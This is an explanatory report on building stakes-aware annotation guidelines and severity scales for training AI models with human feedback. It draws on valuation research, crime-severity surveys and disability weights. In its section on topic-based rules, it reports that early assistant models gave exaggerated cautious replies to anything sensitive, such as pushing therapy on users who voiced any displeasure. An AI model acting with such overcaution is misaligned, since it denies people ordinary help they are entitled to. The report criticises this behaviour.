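Other developers keep harm out of the main judgement. In the criteria for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must not "factor in any safety concerns". This prevents a vague sense of danger from influencing the helpfulness rating. But the number of people at risk cannot affect that rating either, so any information about magnitude has to come from a separate harm label. If that label is only "safe" or "unsafe", a response that endangers the household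 gets the same label as one that endangers the town.

Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results class topics as "Your Money or Your Life" if they could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Raters apply stricter standards to pages on these topics. To decide whether a topic belongs, they ask whether a careful person would look for an expert and whether even minor inaccuracies could cause harm. Subject area alone does not decide this. When to go to an emergency room is a clear case, how often to replace a toothbrush is a possible one, and how often to wash jeans is an unlikely one. The guidelines are for rating web pages, not AI responses, and they don't specify how much stricter raters should be when more people are at risk.

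The most complete lists of factors are in documents that developers wrote mainly for models. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes all four dimensions on the target sheet among its considerations for weighing a potential harm: its probability, its severity, whether it can be reversed and how many people it would affect. Other considerations include whether the people at risk consented and how much the model's help adds to what is freely available. The constitution also recommends thinking about everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little with it. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, calls for particular caution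 and open expression of uncertainty when someone may take significant action based on an answer.

A developer could adapt either document for annotators, but a list of factors is not a rule for weighing them. Two annotators who carefully consider probability, severity, reversibility and the number affected can still disagree about whether a small chance of grave harm outweighs a small but certain loss.

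### How rules based on topics misfire

Topic is a convenient but unreliable substitute for stakes, because annotators can recognise it quickly but it doesn't always match the potential for harm. Little can go wrong with a medical question about how long to leave a plaster on a grazed knee. But a response to a household question about removing limescale from a shower could fill the bathroom with chlorine gas if it recommends mixing bleach with vinegar.

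The damage from such errors depends on how the grave cases are distributed across topics. In a hypothetical project with 1,000 prompts, 200 are on listed topics such as medicine and law, and 20 of those could lead to grave harm. Another 20 grave cases are scattered among the remaining 800 prompts. Annotators who follow the topic list will wrongly treat 180 prompts as grave and miss 20 of the 40 that are.

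Excessive caution is also a problem. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that early versions of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness. They did not trace it to a topic rule in the annotation guidelines, but one would expect the same kind of behaviour if a reward model's training labels favoured caution whenever a subject sounded serious.

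Annotators can still use a topic list to decide when to look more closely. They then ask what would happen if somebody followed the response and it was wrong, and how many people that would affect. On prompts outside the list, they would catch the bleach example by asking a quick version of the same question.

### A guideline for the chlorine example

The weak form of a stakes-aware guideline is "Consider the stakes when you choose between responses." In the example of the repaired pump, one annotator will follow this guideline by reasoning that drinking water is always serious and choosing the $2,000 laboratory test even for a household of four. Another will follow it by reasoning that the pump is already fixed and skipping the test for a town.

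A usable form needs a rule that can produce either answer. The one below uses the same invented figures as before, and nobody has tested it on annotators.

> Use this rule when one response recommends a precaution that costs money and the other recommends going without it. Multiply the number of people who drink the water by the chance that skipping the precaution would put each of them in hospital, then multiply the result by $20,000, the loss assigned to each admission. Choose the response that recommends the precaution if this expected loss is greater than the precaution's cost. For a $2,000 test and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person, choose the test if the supply serves more than 1,000 people. If it serves 4 people, the expected loss is $8, so choose the response that skips the test, even though the question is about drinking water. A friendlier tone can decide the choice only when the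 loss and the cost are about equal.

The counterexample does the most to prevent misreading. Without it, annotators who expect a safety guideline to favour caution may assume that the threshold exists only to make the rule look balanced. The calculation behind the threshold also matters, because the risk varies between prompts. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 per person, the threshold would fall to 100 people, and annotators who had memorised "1,000" would misjudge every supply serving between 100 and 1,000 people.

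Annotators who apply this rule still have to judge what the responses would lead people to do. Suppose the response that skips the test also tells the operator to check the chlorine level with a cheap kit, and an annotator thinks this would prevent half of the admissions. That would halve the expected loss and raise the switching point to 2,000 people. The guideline should include a case like this, or annotators may apply the threshold without reading the responses closely.

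For other subjects, the rule can refer to levels on a severity scale instead of hospital admissions. It still needs to specify how much is worth giving up to avoid each level.

### Can people learn to follow such a rule?

Cummings and Osborne found that experience could change hypothetical votes about as much as a warning did. Some of their groups voted on one cause hypothetically and then for real, before voting hypothetically on another. In that last vote, 28 per cent said "yes" to land conservation and 22 per cent to the water guides, compared with 43 and 46 per cent among people without this practice. Those who had practised knew what a real vote felt like, but annotators rarely get an equivalent experience because they don't see what happens to an operator who follows a bad answer.

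The most direct evidence on teaching people a rule for comparisons comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system with a reward model. They reasoned that every method of fitting a reward model assumes something about how people choose. They tried to get people to choose in the assumed way instead of changing the assumption to match the people.

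Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid and chose between them. Each ordinary move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, reaching the goal earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. All participants learned these values first. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules. Under the first, partial return, the better path is the one with the higher score so far. Under the second, regret, it is the one that falls less far short of the best possible play:

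regret = best score possible from the start − (score so far + best score still possible from the end of the path)

In an invented example, a van starts five squares from the goal. Path A goes three squares the wrong way, ends on a coin and scores −2. Path B goes three squares towards the goal and scores −3. The first rule favours A. But from the end of B the van can still earn 49 points, for a total of 46, the best possible. From the end of A it can earn only 43, for a total of 41. B has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 5, so the second rule favours B.

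The researchers tested three interventions: displaying the relevant figures next to each path, teaching people the rule beforehand, and changing only the wording of the question. They gave the control groups no help and asked them which path they preferred (or, in the display experiment, which path showed better behaviour). The table shows how many choices agreed with the rule the researchers were aiming for.

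| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display of the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
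| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures worked for both rules, even though nobody told participants to use them. But it required knowing the correct score of every path, and a developer never has correct scores for real responses.

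In training, people learned to calculate the relevant figure and practised on three paths with feedback. They then judged six pairs without guidance, saw a worked example and judged six more pairs with feedback on each. Next, the researchers told them how not to choose, for instance by a path's future prospects when the rule concerned only the score so far. After six more practice pairs, they judged 50 pairs without help. In this final part, the question also included the rule ("which path has the highest score so far?"), so the result combines the effects of training and wording. Sessions with training took about twice as long as those without.

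When people moved on to a second game, set in space, training still worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to do the calculation. They also note that people in the control group already tended to choose by regret, which left less room for improvement.

The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The first raised agreement by about 10 points. The second made no significant difference. Agreement was slightly lower than in the control group, although the paper's summary table marks the result as a small improvement. In a version of the game with random jumps between tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly shifted choices towards its intended rule,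 and one significantly shifted them towards the other rule. Developers therefore can't assume that a plausible question will have the intended effect.

These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. In each training group, ten people made about 500 choices, and the tests treat those choices as if they were independent. The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or chose a path that hit a sheep over one that didn't. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Better agreement also did not always produce a better reward model. Training on partial return led to poor results when the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices, which they attribute to a known weakness of that method.

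No participant judged text, harm to people or the size of anything except a game score, so any lesson for stakes-aware guidelines is an inference. The experiments support giving annotators practice with feedback rather than only changing the wording. For the water supply rule, a developer could write practice pairs far below and far above the switching point and explain the right answer after each. Some pairs should be ones where the tempting shortcut ("water is serious, so choose the test") gives the wrong answer. The rule should also be easy to calculate, given the results for regret.

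### Whose values end up in the labels

One objection is that such training replaces the annotator's values with the designer's. If a developer teaches people to count an admission as $20,000 and then collects labels that reflect this figure, the developer has learned nothing about what people care about.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only how they turn those values into a choice. This is plausible in their game, because everyone had learned the same point values and the rules differed only in how to use them. But their survey of participants gives the objection some support. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for people trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. In the second game, 86 per cent of choices followed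 the partial return rule, even though its average rating was only 4.8.

The reply works better for some parts of a guideline than for others. Telling annotators to multiply the risk by the number of people helps those who care about every victim but handle large numbers badly, without changing how bad they think an admission is. But the $20,000 figure is itself a value judgement, so annotators who use it are applying the policy lead's view.

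That may be what the developer wants. Labels made without a rule aren't a pure record of human values either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and other work in which annotators interpreted general principles such as harmlessness very differently. A written figure at least lets outsiders see the judgement and argue with it, but a developer who imposes one should not describe the resulting labels as what people prefer.

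A developer can also measure how far the rule departs from annotators' own views by asking a random group to judge the pump pairs before they see the rule. Suppose most of them choose the $2,000 test for a supply of 100 people, where the expected number of admissions is 0.01. If they understood the figures, they are treating an admission as worse than a loss of $200,000, which is ten times the guideline's $20,000. The policy lead then has to defend the guideline's figure or change it.

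## Building and calibrating a severity scale

The rule for the water pump works because all the harm in that example consists of hospital admissions. Annotators on a larger project also encounter burns, fraud and bad legal advice. A severity scale is an ordered set of harm levels, each with a description or example, that lets them place these very different harms on one list. Valuation researchers have written such scales for decades, and several AI datasets now include one.

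### Levels that people can recognise

In the early 1980s, Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson wanted to know what Americans would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. Few people can put a value on dissolved oxygen, so Mitchell and Carson used a water quality ladder from the research institute Resources for the Future. The ladder runs from 0 to 10, with water fit for boating at about 2.5, for fishing at about 5 and for swimming at about 7. Scientists can link each rung to chemical measurements, but respondents only have to imagine what they could do in the water.

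The ladder assumes that water always becomes fit for these uses in the same order. A lake damaged by acid rain may be pleasant to swim in but have no fish, in which case it has no proper place on the ladder.

The EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire, avoids this problem by rating five dimensions separately: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version each dimension has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible descriptions of a person's health. The drawback is that researchers have to run separate studies to find out how bad severe pain is compared with, for example, being unable to wash.

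For annotators, a level should describe something an observer could check, such as a night in hospital, because people will disagree about what counts as "serious". It should also cover only one dimension and not overlap with other levels.

Even official scales can fall short of this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of whether AI models repeat doctors' mistakes, sorts the mistakes into five classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Its definitions mostly refer to the treatment a patient would need, which a doctor can judge. But "moderate" and "severe" can both include permanent harm, which the definitions distinguish only by the word "major".

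When two people gave different labels, the researchers kept the more severe one, which shifts the dataset towards higher severity. As a hypothetical example, if each person independently labels one level too high 10 per cent of the time and one level too low 10 per cent of the time, the final label will be too high in 19 per cent of cases and too low in 1 per cent.

### Why people agreed on punishment but not on dollars

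A developer also has to decide whether the scale should have an upper limit. The best evidence on this comes from law. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an Exxon-funded experiment on punitive damages, the money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment on top of compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment less technically.

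The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a product had injured a customer, and assumed that the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how much it deserved punishment, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

To see how predictable real juries might be, the researchers simulated them. They drew 12 answers at random for each of the 28 versions of the cases, took the median as the jury's verdict, and then repeated this with new draws. The table shows the correlation between the verdicts in one round and those in another, where 1 would be perfect.

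| Question | Scale | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outrageous? | 0–6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How much punishment? | 0–6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How much money? | Dollars, no upper limit | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the variation in people's numbers to the lack of a "modulus", a fixed value for one example that shows people what size of number to use. Without one, one person may rate a stimulus 200 and a stronger one 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. Both judge the second stimulus to be two and a half times as strong as the first, but their numbers are very different.

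They suggested asking juries for a punishment rating and converting it into dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample. In 25 of the 28 cases, this method came closer to the sample's median award than asking a jury for dollars did, and the typical error was less than half as large. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages How Juries Decide* describes later experiments with more than 600 mock juries in which dollar awards stayed erratic even after jurors deliberated.

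These experiments are a good reason to ask annotators to rate severity in equivalent hospital admissions, which have a unit, rather than in unlimited "harm points", although none of the participants annotated AI responses.

People can agree closely on a rating without responding to magnitude, however. For some cases the researchers varied how badly the customer was hurt. Punishment ratings rose slightly with the injury and average awards rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million, but outrage ratings, on which people agreed very well, did not change. Annotators asked how "unacceptable" a response is might also ignore the size of the harm, so the question should be about consequences.

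### Crowding at the top

A bounded scale leaves little room to distinguish the worst cases. For two cases against large companies, the mean punishment ratings on a 0–6 scale were 5.14 and 4.95, while the median awards were $2,000,000 and $560,000. Dollar answers are noisy, so part of the gap between the awards may be chance, but the rating scale could not have shown a gap that large. If 4.95 stood for $560,000, a proportional rating for $2,000,000 would be almost 18.

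Separating how badly each person is harmed from how many people are harmed works better than adding points to the top of the scale, which would help only until someone thought of a larger disaster. Harm to one person has a natural upper limit (most people would put it at or near death), so a short, bounded scale suits it. The number of people harmed has no such limit, but it doesn't need a scale because it is already a count.

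### Severity levels and weights in existing datasets

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) labels 265,000 question-answer pairs and gives each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. The scale draws on film and game ratings, American emergency planning and Anthropic's safety policy. Minor harm is slight and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm calls for the government or professionals, and severe harm affects groups and requires national or international resources. The levels have no numerical weights.

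Even the written guidelines apply these definitions inconsistently. In one worked example, an answer tells a pupil to beat a classmate with an iron rod, and Ji and colleagues class it as minor because the beating is unlikely to kill. Yet their list of physical harms reserves "minor" for everyday scrapes and puts moderate to severe injuries one level up. Annotators who learn from the example will label such cases differently from those who learn from the list.

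Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82 to 88 per cent between annotators, checkers, researchers and GPT-4, but give no separate figure for severity. The annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels, which probably raised their agreement with it. A classifier trained on the finished labels was 85 per cent accurate overall, but caught only 64 per cent of the severe cases and 47 per cent of the minor ones.

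Translation researchers weight errors by severity, often using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and rate how serious it is. In a widely used version from 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google counted most minor errors as 1 and most major ones as 5, with 0.1 for small punctuation errors and 25 for text that was not a translation. They chose 5 because it gave stable rankings of translation systems and still distinguished between them. That makes sense for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that a major error such as a wrong drug dose is only as bad as five minor ones such as clumsy phrases.

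In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, doctors set the weight of each criterion. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible sum.

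This lets good features make up for a dangerous error. Suppose the positive criteria for the chlorine question add up to 30 points (all point values here are invented). A polished response that gives the wrong limit misses 5 of those points and loses another 10 for the danger, so it scores (25 − 10)/30, or 50 per cent. A correct but sparse response that earns 15 points gets the same score. A developer who finds this unacceptable can add a rule that certain errors fail a response whatever else it contains.

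*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses GPT-4o to score harm from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm gets 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm 7 to 10. A single death and a catastrophe therefore fall in the same band, and when the researchers average the scores, ten harms at level 1 count as much as one at level 10. A week in hospital followed by full recovery doesn't clearly fit any band, because the harm is reversible but hardly minor.

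Most checks don't test whether people can tell the levels apart. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes AIMS, a set of borderline prompts that annotators placed on four levels of harm. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model scores counselling conversations from 1 to 5, and in *DisaBench* (2026), four people rate harms to disabled people. In the table, κ and α measure agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

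| Scheme | Who chose the level | What the check compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paved with True Intents* | Annotators | Two classes, after merging the four levels | κ = 0.55 |
| *MHSafeEval* | A language model | Harmful or not, against two experts | 78–87%, κ = 0.33–0.39 |
| *DisaBench* | Annotators | Dimensions of severity | α = 0.43–0.56 |

The check in *MHSafeEval* counted every score of 2 or more as "harmful", so it could not detect when a model confused 2 with 5. Its agreement percentages also look better than its κ values because raters often agree by chance when most cases are harmful. If two raters each call 85 per cent of cases harmful at random, they will agree 74.5 per cent of the time. Actual agreement of 84 per cent would then give a κ of only (0.84 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.37.

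### Five levels for the chlorine example

The scale below rates how much a wrong answer about chlorine harms one person. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on annotators.

| Level | What happens to the person |
|---|---|
| 1 | Notices a bad taste or smell but has no symptoms |
| 2 | Has symptoms that pass without treatment |
| 3 | Needs treatment from a doctor or nurse, but no night in hospital |
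| 4 | Needs at least one night in hospital and survives |
| 5 | Dies |

Annotators choose the highest level the person reaches, or tick "no harm". They record lasting injury in a separate box, which keeps reversibility out of the levels. The number of people has its own field, and the likelihood comes from the fact panel. If an error harms people to different degrees, annotators enter a number for each level, for example 400 people at level 4 and 3,000 at level 2. Recording only the worst level would make one death look the same as one death plus 400 hospital admissions.

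Level 4 gives the same label to a month in intensive care and one night of observation, so the scale loses a real difference in severity. The developer could split the level by length of stay, but few annotators could predict that. Asking a few annotators to sort some cases before adding a level would help show whether they can use the distinction.

The levels are also only an order until somebody assigns exchange rates between them.

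### When one label carries both severity and number

*PKU-SafeRLHF* uses a single scale for how badly each person is harmed and how many people are affected. Under physical harm, Ji and colleagues class both the death of one person and mild discomfort in a group as "moderate", and reserve "severe" for large-scale injuries or deaths. Anyone who later reads the label "moderate" can't tell which of these very different harms the annotator had in mind.

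The damage depends on how the developer uses the label. For example, the wrong limit puts 4 people in hospital in a supply serving 400 and 400 people in hospital in a supply serving 40,000. Suppose each level counts ten times as much as the one below, which fits the target sheet's figure of 1,000 bad tastes to one admission. An annotator with only one label might give the small supply a 4 and raise the large one to 5 because so many people are ill.

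| What the developer uses | Supply of 400 | Supply of 40,000 | Rise in recorded harm | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate severity and number | Level 4, 4 people | Level 4, 400 people | 100 times | 1 |
| The single label | Level 4 | Level 5 | 10 times | 0.5 |
| The single label multiplied by the number | Level 4, 4 people | Level 5, 400 people | 1,000 times | 1.5 |

The single label's elasticity is below the target sheet's minimum of 0.8. Multiplying the label by the number of people overshoots the target, because the annotator had already taken that number into account.

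An auditor can check for this mistake with a split-sample test that changes only the size of the supply. With a larger supply, the number affected should rise and the severity label should stay the same. If severity also rises, annotators are letting the number of people affected influence a judgement that should be about one person.

### Gold items and practice

Annotators who have read the five descriptions may still apply them differently. A developer can calibrate the annotators with a gold set, a collection of items for which specialists have already agreed on the correct level. None of the studies here tested whether the following procedure makes annotators more sensitive to magnitude.

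Two or more specialists independently label each candidate item and write down their reasons. Items they agree on can join the gold set. If they disagree, either the level descriptions need work or the item is borderline and both levels should count as correct. A set of 60 items might have 12 at each level, because a random sample of real work would contain hardly any deaths and would give annotators little practice where mistakes matter most.

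New annotators first label some of the gold items, and after each one they see the correct severity level and the reason for it. Practice with feedback helped people apply a simple rule in the delivery game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, though that rule concerned game scores. After this training, annotators take a test without feedback on gold items they haven't seen.

The developer should look at the test results level by level. If only 5 of 100 test items are at levels 4 and 5, an annotator who puts all five at level 1 can still score 95 per cent. The developer should also look at the size of each mistake, since confusing death with a bad taste is worse than confusing two neighbouring levels.

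Checks have to continue once the main annotation begins. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 first inspected 20 per cent of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80 per cent of those labels passed. Human checkers then sampled 10 per cent and required 85 per cent to pass, and researchers made a final check. When samples are small, a substandard batch can pass by chance. If the human checkers sample 50 labels from a batch in which only 80 per cent are right, the batch will still pass about one time in five.

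### Separating severity from strictness

Some differences between annotators will remain however much they practice. The annotators in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically (correlation 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When a strict annotator and a lenient one label different items, a simple average reflects the annotators' strictness as well as the severity of the items.

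A many-facet Rasch model can separate the two. It is a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners also differ in strictness. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 social media comments. They began by describing eight levels, from supportive speech through bias and dehumanisation to calls for genocide. Then 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment they saw, and the researchers combined the answers with this formula:

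ln(P(label k) / P(label k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how demanding the question is ("does it call for genocide?" demands more than "is it insulting?"). The annotator's own bar is α, and τₖ is how hard it is to move from label k − 1 to label k. An annotator with a high α gives low harm ratings, and so is lenient. This is easy to misread because for ratings of quality, a higher value means a stricter rater, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), where people and models rate summaries.

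Annotators need to rate some of the same items. Without this overlap, the model can't distinguish a strict annotator from one who happened to get more severe items. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, each annotator rated 26 comments, 6 of them from a common reference set.

In an invented case that illustrates the correction, two annotators choose between levels 3 and 4 of the chlorine scale, adapted to other topics. There is only one question and one step, so δ and τ can both be 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that items within each set are equally severe and that the two values of α average 0.

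| | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reference items placed at level 4 | 88 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Log-odds on the reference items | ln(88/12) ≈ 2 | ln(50/50) = 0 |
| Estimated α | −1 | +1 |
| New items placed at level 4 | 73 of 100, on drug doses | 50 of 100, on electrical repairs |
| Log-odds on the new items | ln(73/27) ≈ 1 | ln(50/50) = 0 |
| Estimated θ of the new items (log-odds + α) | 0 | 1 |

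Once the model adjusts for annotators' strictness, the errors about electrical repairs come out as worse than the errors about drug doses. In the raw labels, the order is reversed.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators don't have to give identical labels, as long as each annotator is consistent. Their scores had a reliability of 94 per cent, enough to distinguish five or six bands of comments. This is fewer than the eight levels they had described, so a ten-level scale may have more levels than its scores can distinguish.

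The correction removes differences between annotators, so it can't detect magnitude blindness that they all share. If every annotator overlooks the difference in severity between a rash and a burn, the model will fit well and give both the same θ. Also, θ doesn't measure the amount of harm. The gap between two items' θ values reflects only how reliably annotators place one above the other, as does the gap between two reward scores.

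A single value of α can also be too simple. Each annotator in *DisaBench* gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, so their strictness depended on the subject. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested for this with nine language models that answered Kennedy and colleagues' ten questions. They allowed each model to be stricter on some questions than on others, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were significant. The models tended to give lower ratings than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

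They also checked whether the answers formed an ordered scale. It should take a more hateful comment to move from "agree" to "strongly agree" than to reach "agree", so each τ should be higher than the last. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the τ values did not follow this order. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (agreement α = 0.758), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. Human annotators also had trouble, and the dataset's creators had already reduced the five answers about genocide to two.

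When annotators can't tell two severity levels apart, the usual fix is to merge them. At the top of the scale, merging loses the distinctions that a developer worried about magnitude most needs, so it makes sense to try clearer descriptions and more practice items first, and to merge only if annotators still confuse the levels.

### Detecting drift

An annotator's strictness may also change over time. Someone who has read about deaths for a month may start to see a night in hospital as mild. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), models of this family usually assume that a rater's strictness stays constant over time. If an annotator is strict in the first week and lenient in the last, such a model assigns a single α in between, which is wrong for both weeks.

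Repeated items can reveal the change. Ghafouri and colleagues' repeats measure whether people are consistent within a stretch of work, but drift calls for the same items several weeks apart. Suppose an annotator labels 20 gold items in week 1 and again in week 8, and the average falls from 3.1 to 2.8. If the change on individual items has a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so this could be chance. If 20 of 25 annotators move down and only 5 move up, chance is a poor explanation, since so lopsided a split would occur about once in 250 trials. (All these figures are invented.)

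If only one annotator's ratings drift from the gold labels, that annotator probably needs more practice. When the whole group drifts, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a new interface or a run of unusually severe items. A change in the guidelines can also make the whole group drift, but then the gold labels are out of date and the annotators may be right.

Replacing human raters with models partway through a project can also look like drift. All nine of Sachdeva and Boudol's models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human did. Before switching, a developer should have the models label the reference items and estimate a separate α for each model. Otherwise, the same harm will seem more severe after the switch.

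## Reference anchors for comparing harms with benefits

Even a well-calibrated severity scale isn't enough to decide whether many small benefits outweigh one grave harm. Suppose one version of an answer is easier to read for 3,000 people, but an error in it puts one of them in hospital. If better formatting counts as 1 and a hospital admission as 5, the benefit outweighs the harm by 3,000 to 5. If an admission counts as 10,000, the harm outweighs the benefit. Both sets of numbers rank the admission above the formatting, so the order of the levels can't determine which set to use.

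The developer needs an exchange rate between harms and benefits. A reference anchor can supply one because it has a set value, and people judge everything else as a multiple or fraction of that value. Most of the evidence on anchors comes from surveys of the public about crime and illness, so applying it to annotators is an inference except where noted.

### A stolen bicycle worth ten points

In 1977, interviewers asked roughly 60,000 American adults to judge the seriousness of crimes, with each person rating 25 of 204. They began with "A person steals a bicycle parked on the street" and told people that this scored 10. A crime 20 times as serious should get about 200, and a crime half as serious should get 5. Scores had no upper limit, and people gave zero to anything they thought should not be a crime. This method is called magnitude estimation, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics published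 the results in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*.

The researchers, led by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, took the geometric mean of the answers about each crime, which keeps a few enormous numbers from dominating the result. They then divided it by 21.9, their estimate for a theft of $1. An attack that killed the victim had a geometric mean of 778, so its published score is 35.6. Nobody actually rated a theft of $1. The researchers estimated it from larger thefts, whose ratings closely followed the formula

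seriousness = 21.9 × (dollars stolen)^0.27

The exponent is a scope elasticity. Its value means that people considered a theft of $10,000 only about six times as serious as a theft of $10. Their judgments of seriousness rose similarly slowly with the number of victims. Five items concerned a factory that knowingly pollutes a city's water supply.

| Outcome of the pollution | Severity score |
|---|---|
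| One person becomes ill but needs no treatment | 6.9 |
| None stated | 13.0 |
| 20 people become ill but need no treatment | 19.7 |
| One person dies | 19.9 |
| 20 people die | 39.1 |

Twenty deaths scored about twice as high as one, an elasticity of 0.23. If these scores were exchange rates, one death would be about as bad as 20 mild illnesses. Pollution with no stated outcome also scored higher than pollution that caused one mild illness, perhaps because people imagined something worse. Part of the problem is that "serious" covers blame as well as harm, and the factory is equally to blame whether one person dies or 20. The outrage ratings in the punitive damages experiment had a similar weakness.

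The bicycle does not seem to have worked as a unit either. The geometric mean for a theft of $10 was 37.8, compared with 10 for the bicycle, which would make stealing $10 nearly four times as serious as stealing a bicycle. People are unlikely to have believed that. More likely, they used the 10 as a starting point and chose numbers that felt suitably large. Wolfgang's team left the bicycle out of the analysis and warned readers not to compare its 10 with the published scores.

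A pretest with about 2,450 people supports using a scale with no upper limit. On such a scale, people rated a fatal attack 31 times as serious as a theft of $1, compared with 22.5 times on a scale that ended at 1,000.

When a crime combined two harms, the smaller one added less to the score than it would have received alone. The separate scores for a kidnapping and a theft of $10,000 add up to about 33, but the estimate from people who judged the two together is about 26. If annotators do the same, a developer who wants every harm to count should have them judge each harm separately and then add the scores.

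### Weights for illness and injury

The Global Burden of Disease study compares the health people lose to different diseases, using death as an anchor. Each condition has a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), which researchers multiply by the time people spend in that condition. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) estimated weights for 220 conditions by surveying 13,902 people in five countries and another 16,328 online.

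Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and chose the healthier one. The researchers converted these choices into positions on a line with a probit model, in which

P(A healthier than B) = Φ(b − a)

Here a and b are the severities of the two conditions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 84 per cent choose A, the gap between them is about 1. As with reward scores, this gap measures how much people agree and has no fixed relation to death or full health.

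Some of the online respondents therefore also answered population health equivalence questions, in which they compared the benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes. In an invented example, one programme saves 1,000 people from a rapid death and another prevents a lifelong illness in 4,000 people. If respondents are evenly split over which does more for health, then 1,000 × 1 = 4,000 × w, so the illness has a weight, w, of 0.25. Salomon and colleagues asked such questions about 30 conditions and used the answers to place all 220 on the scale from 0 to 1.

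The highest weights were 0.76 for acute schizophrenia and 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis, while the weight for mild anaemia was below 0.01. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

Two sets of weights can rank conditions in a similar order and still differ greatly in size, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that they give similar exchange rates. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a high correlation between Japanese weights and the study's 2013 weights, yet 55 of 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Mild conditions are a particular concern, because small harms are the ones annotators will most often have to compare with small benefits. Many conditions with weights below 0.2 had significantly lower weights in the 2012 paper than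 in an earlier version of the study.

The wording of an anchor also matters. Between the 2010 and 2013 versions, the weight of one condition rose from 0.369 to 0.589. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues concluded that weights are sensitive to details in the descriptions, although whether the condition was temporary or chronic made little difference. A developer who rewords an anchor halfway through a project may therefore change its value unintentionally.

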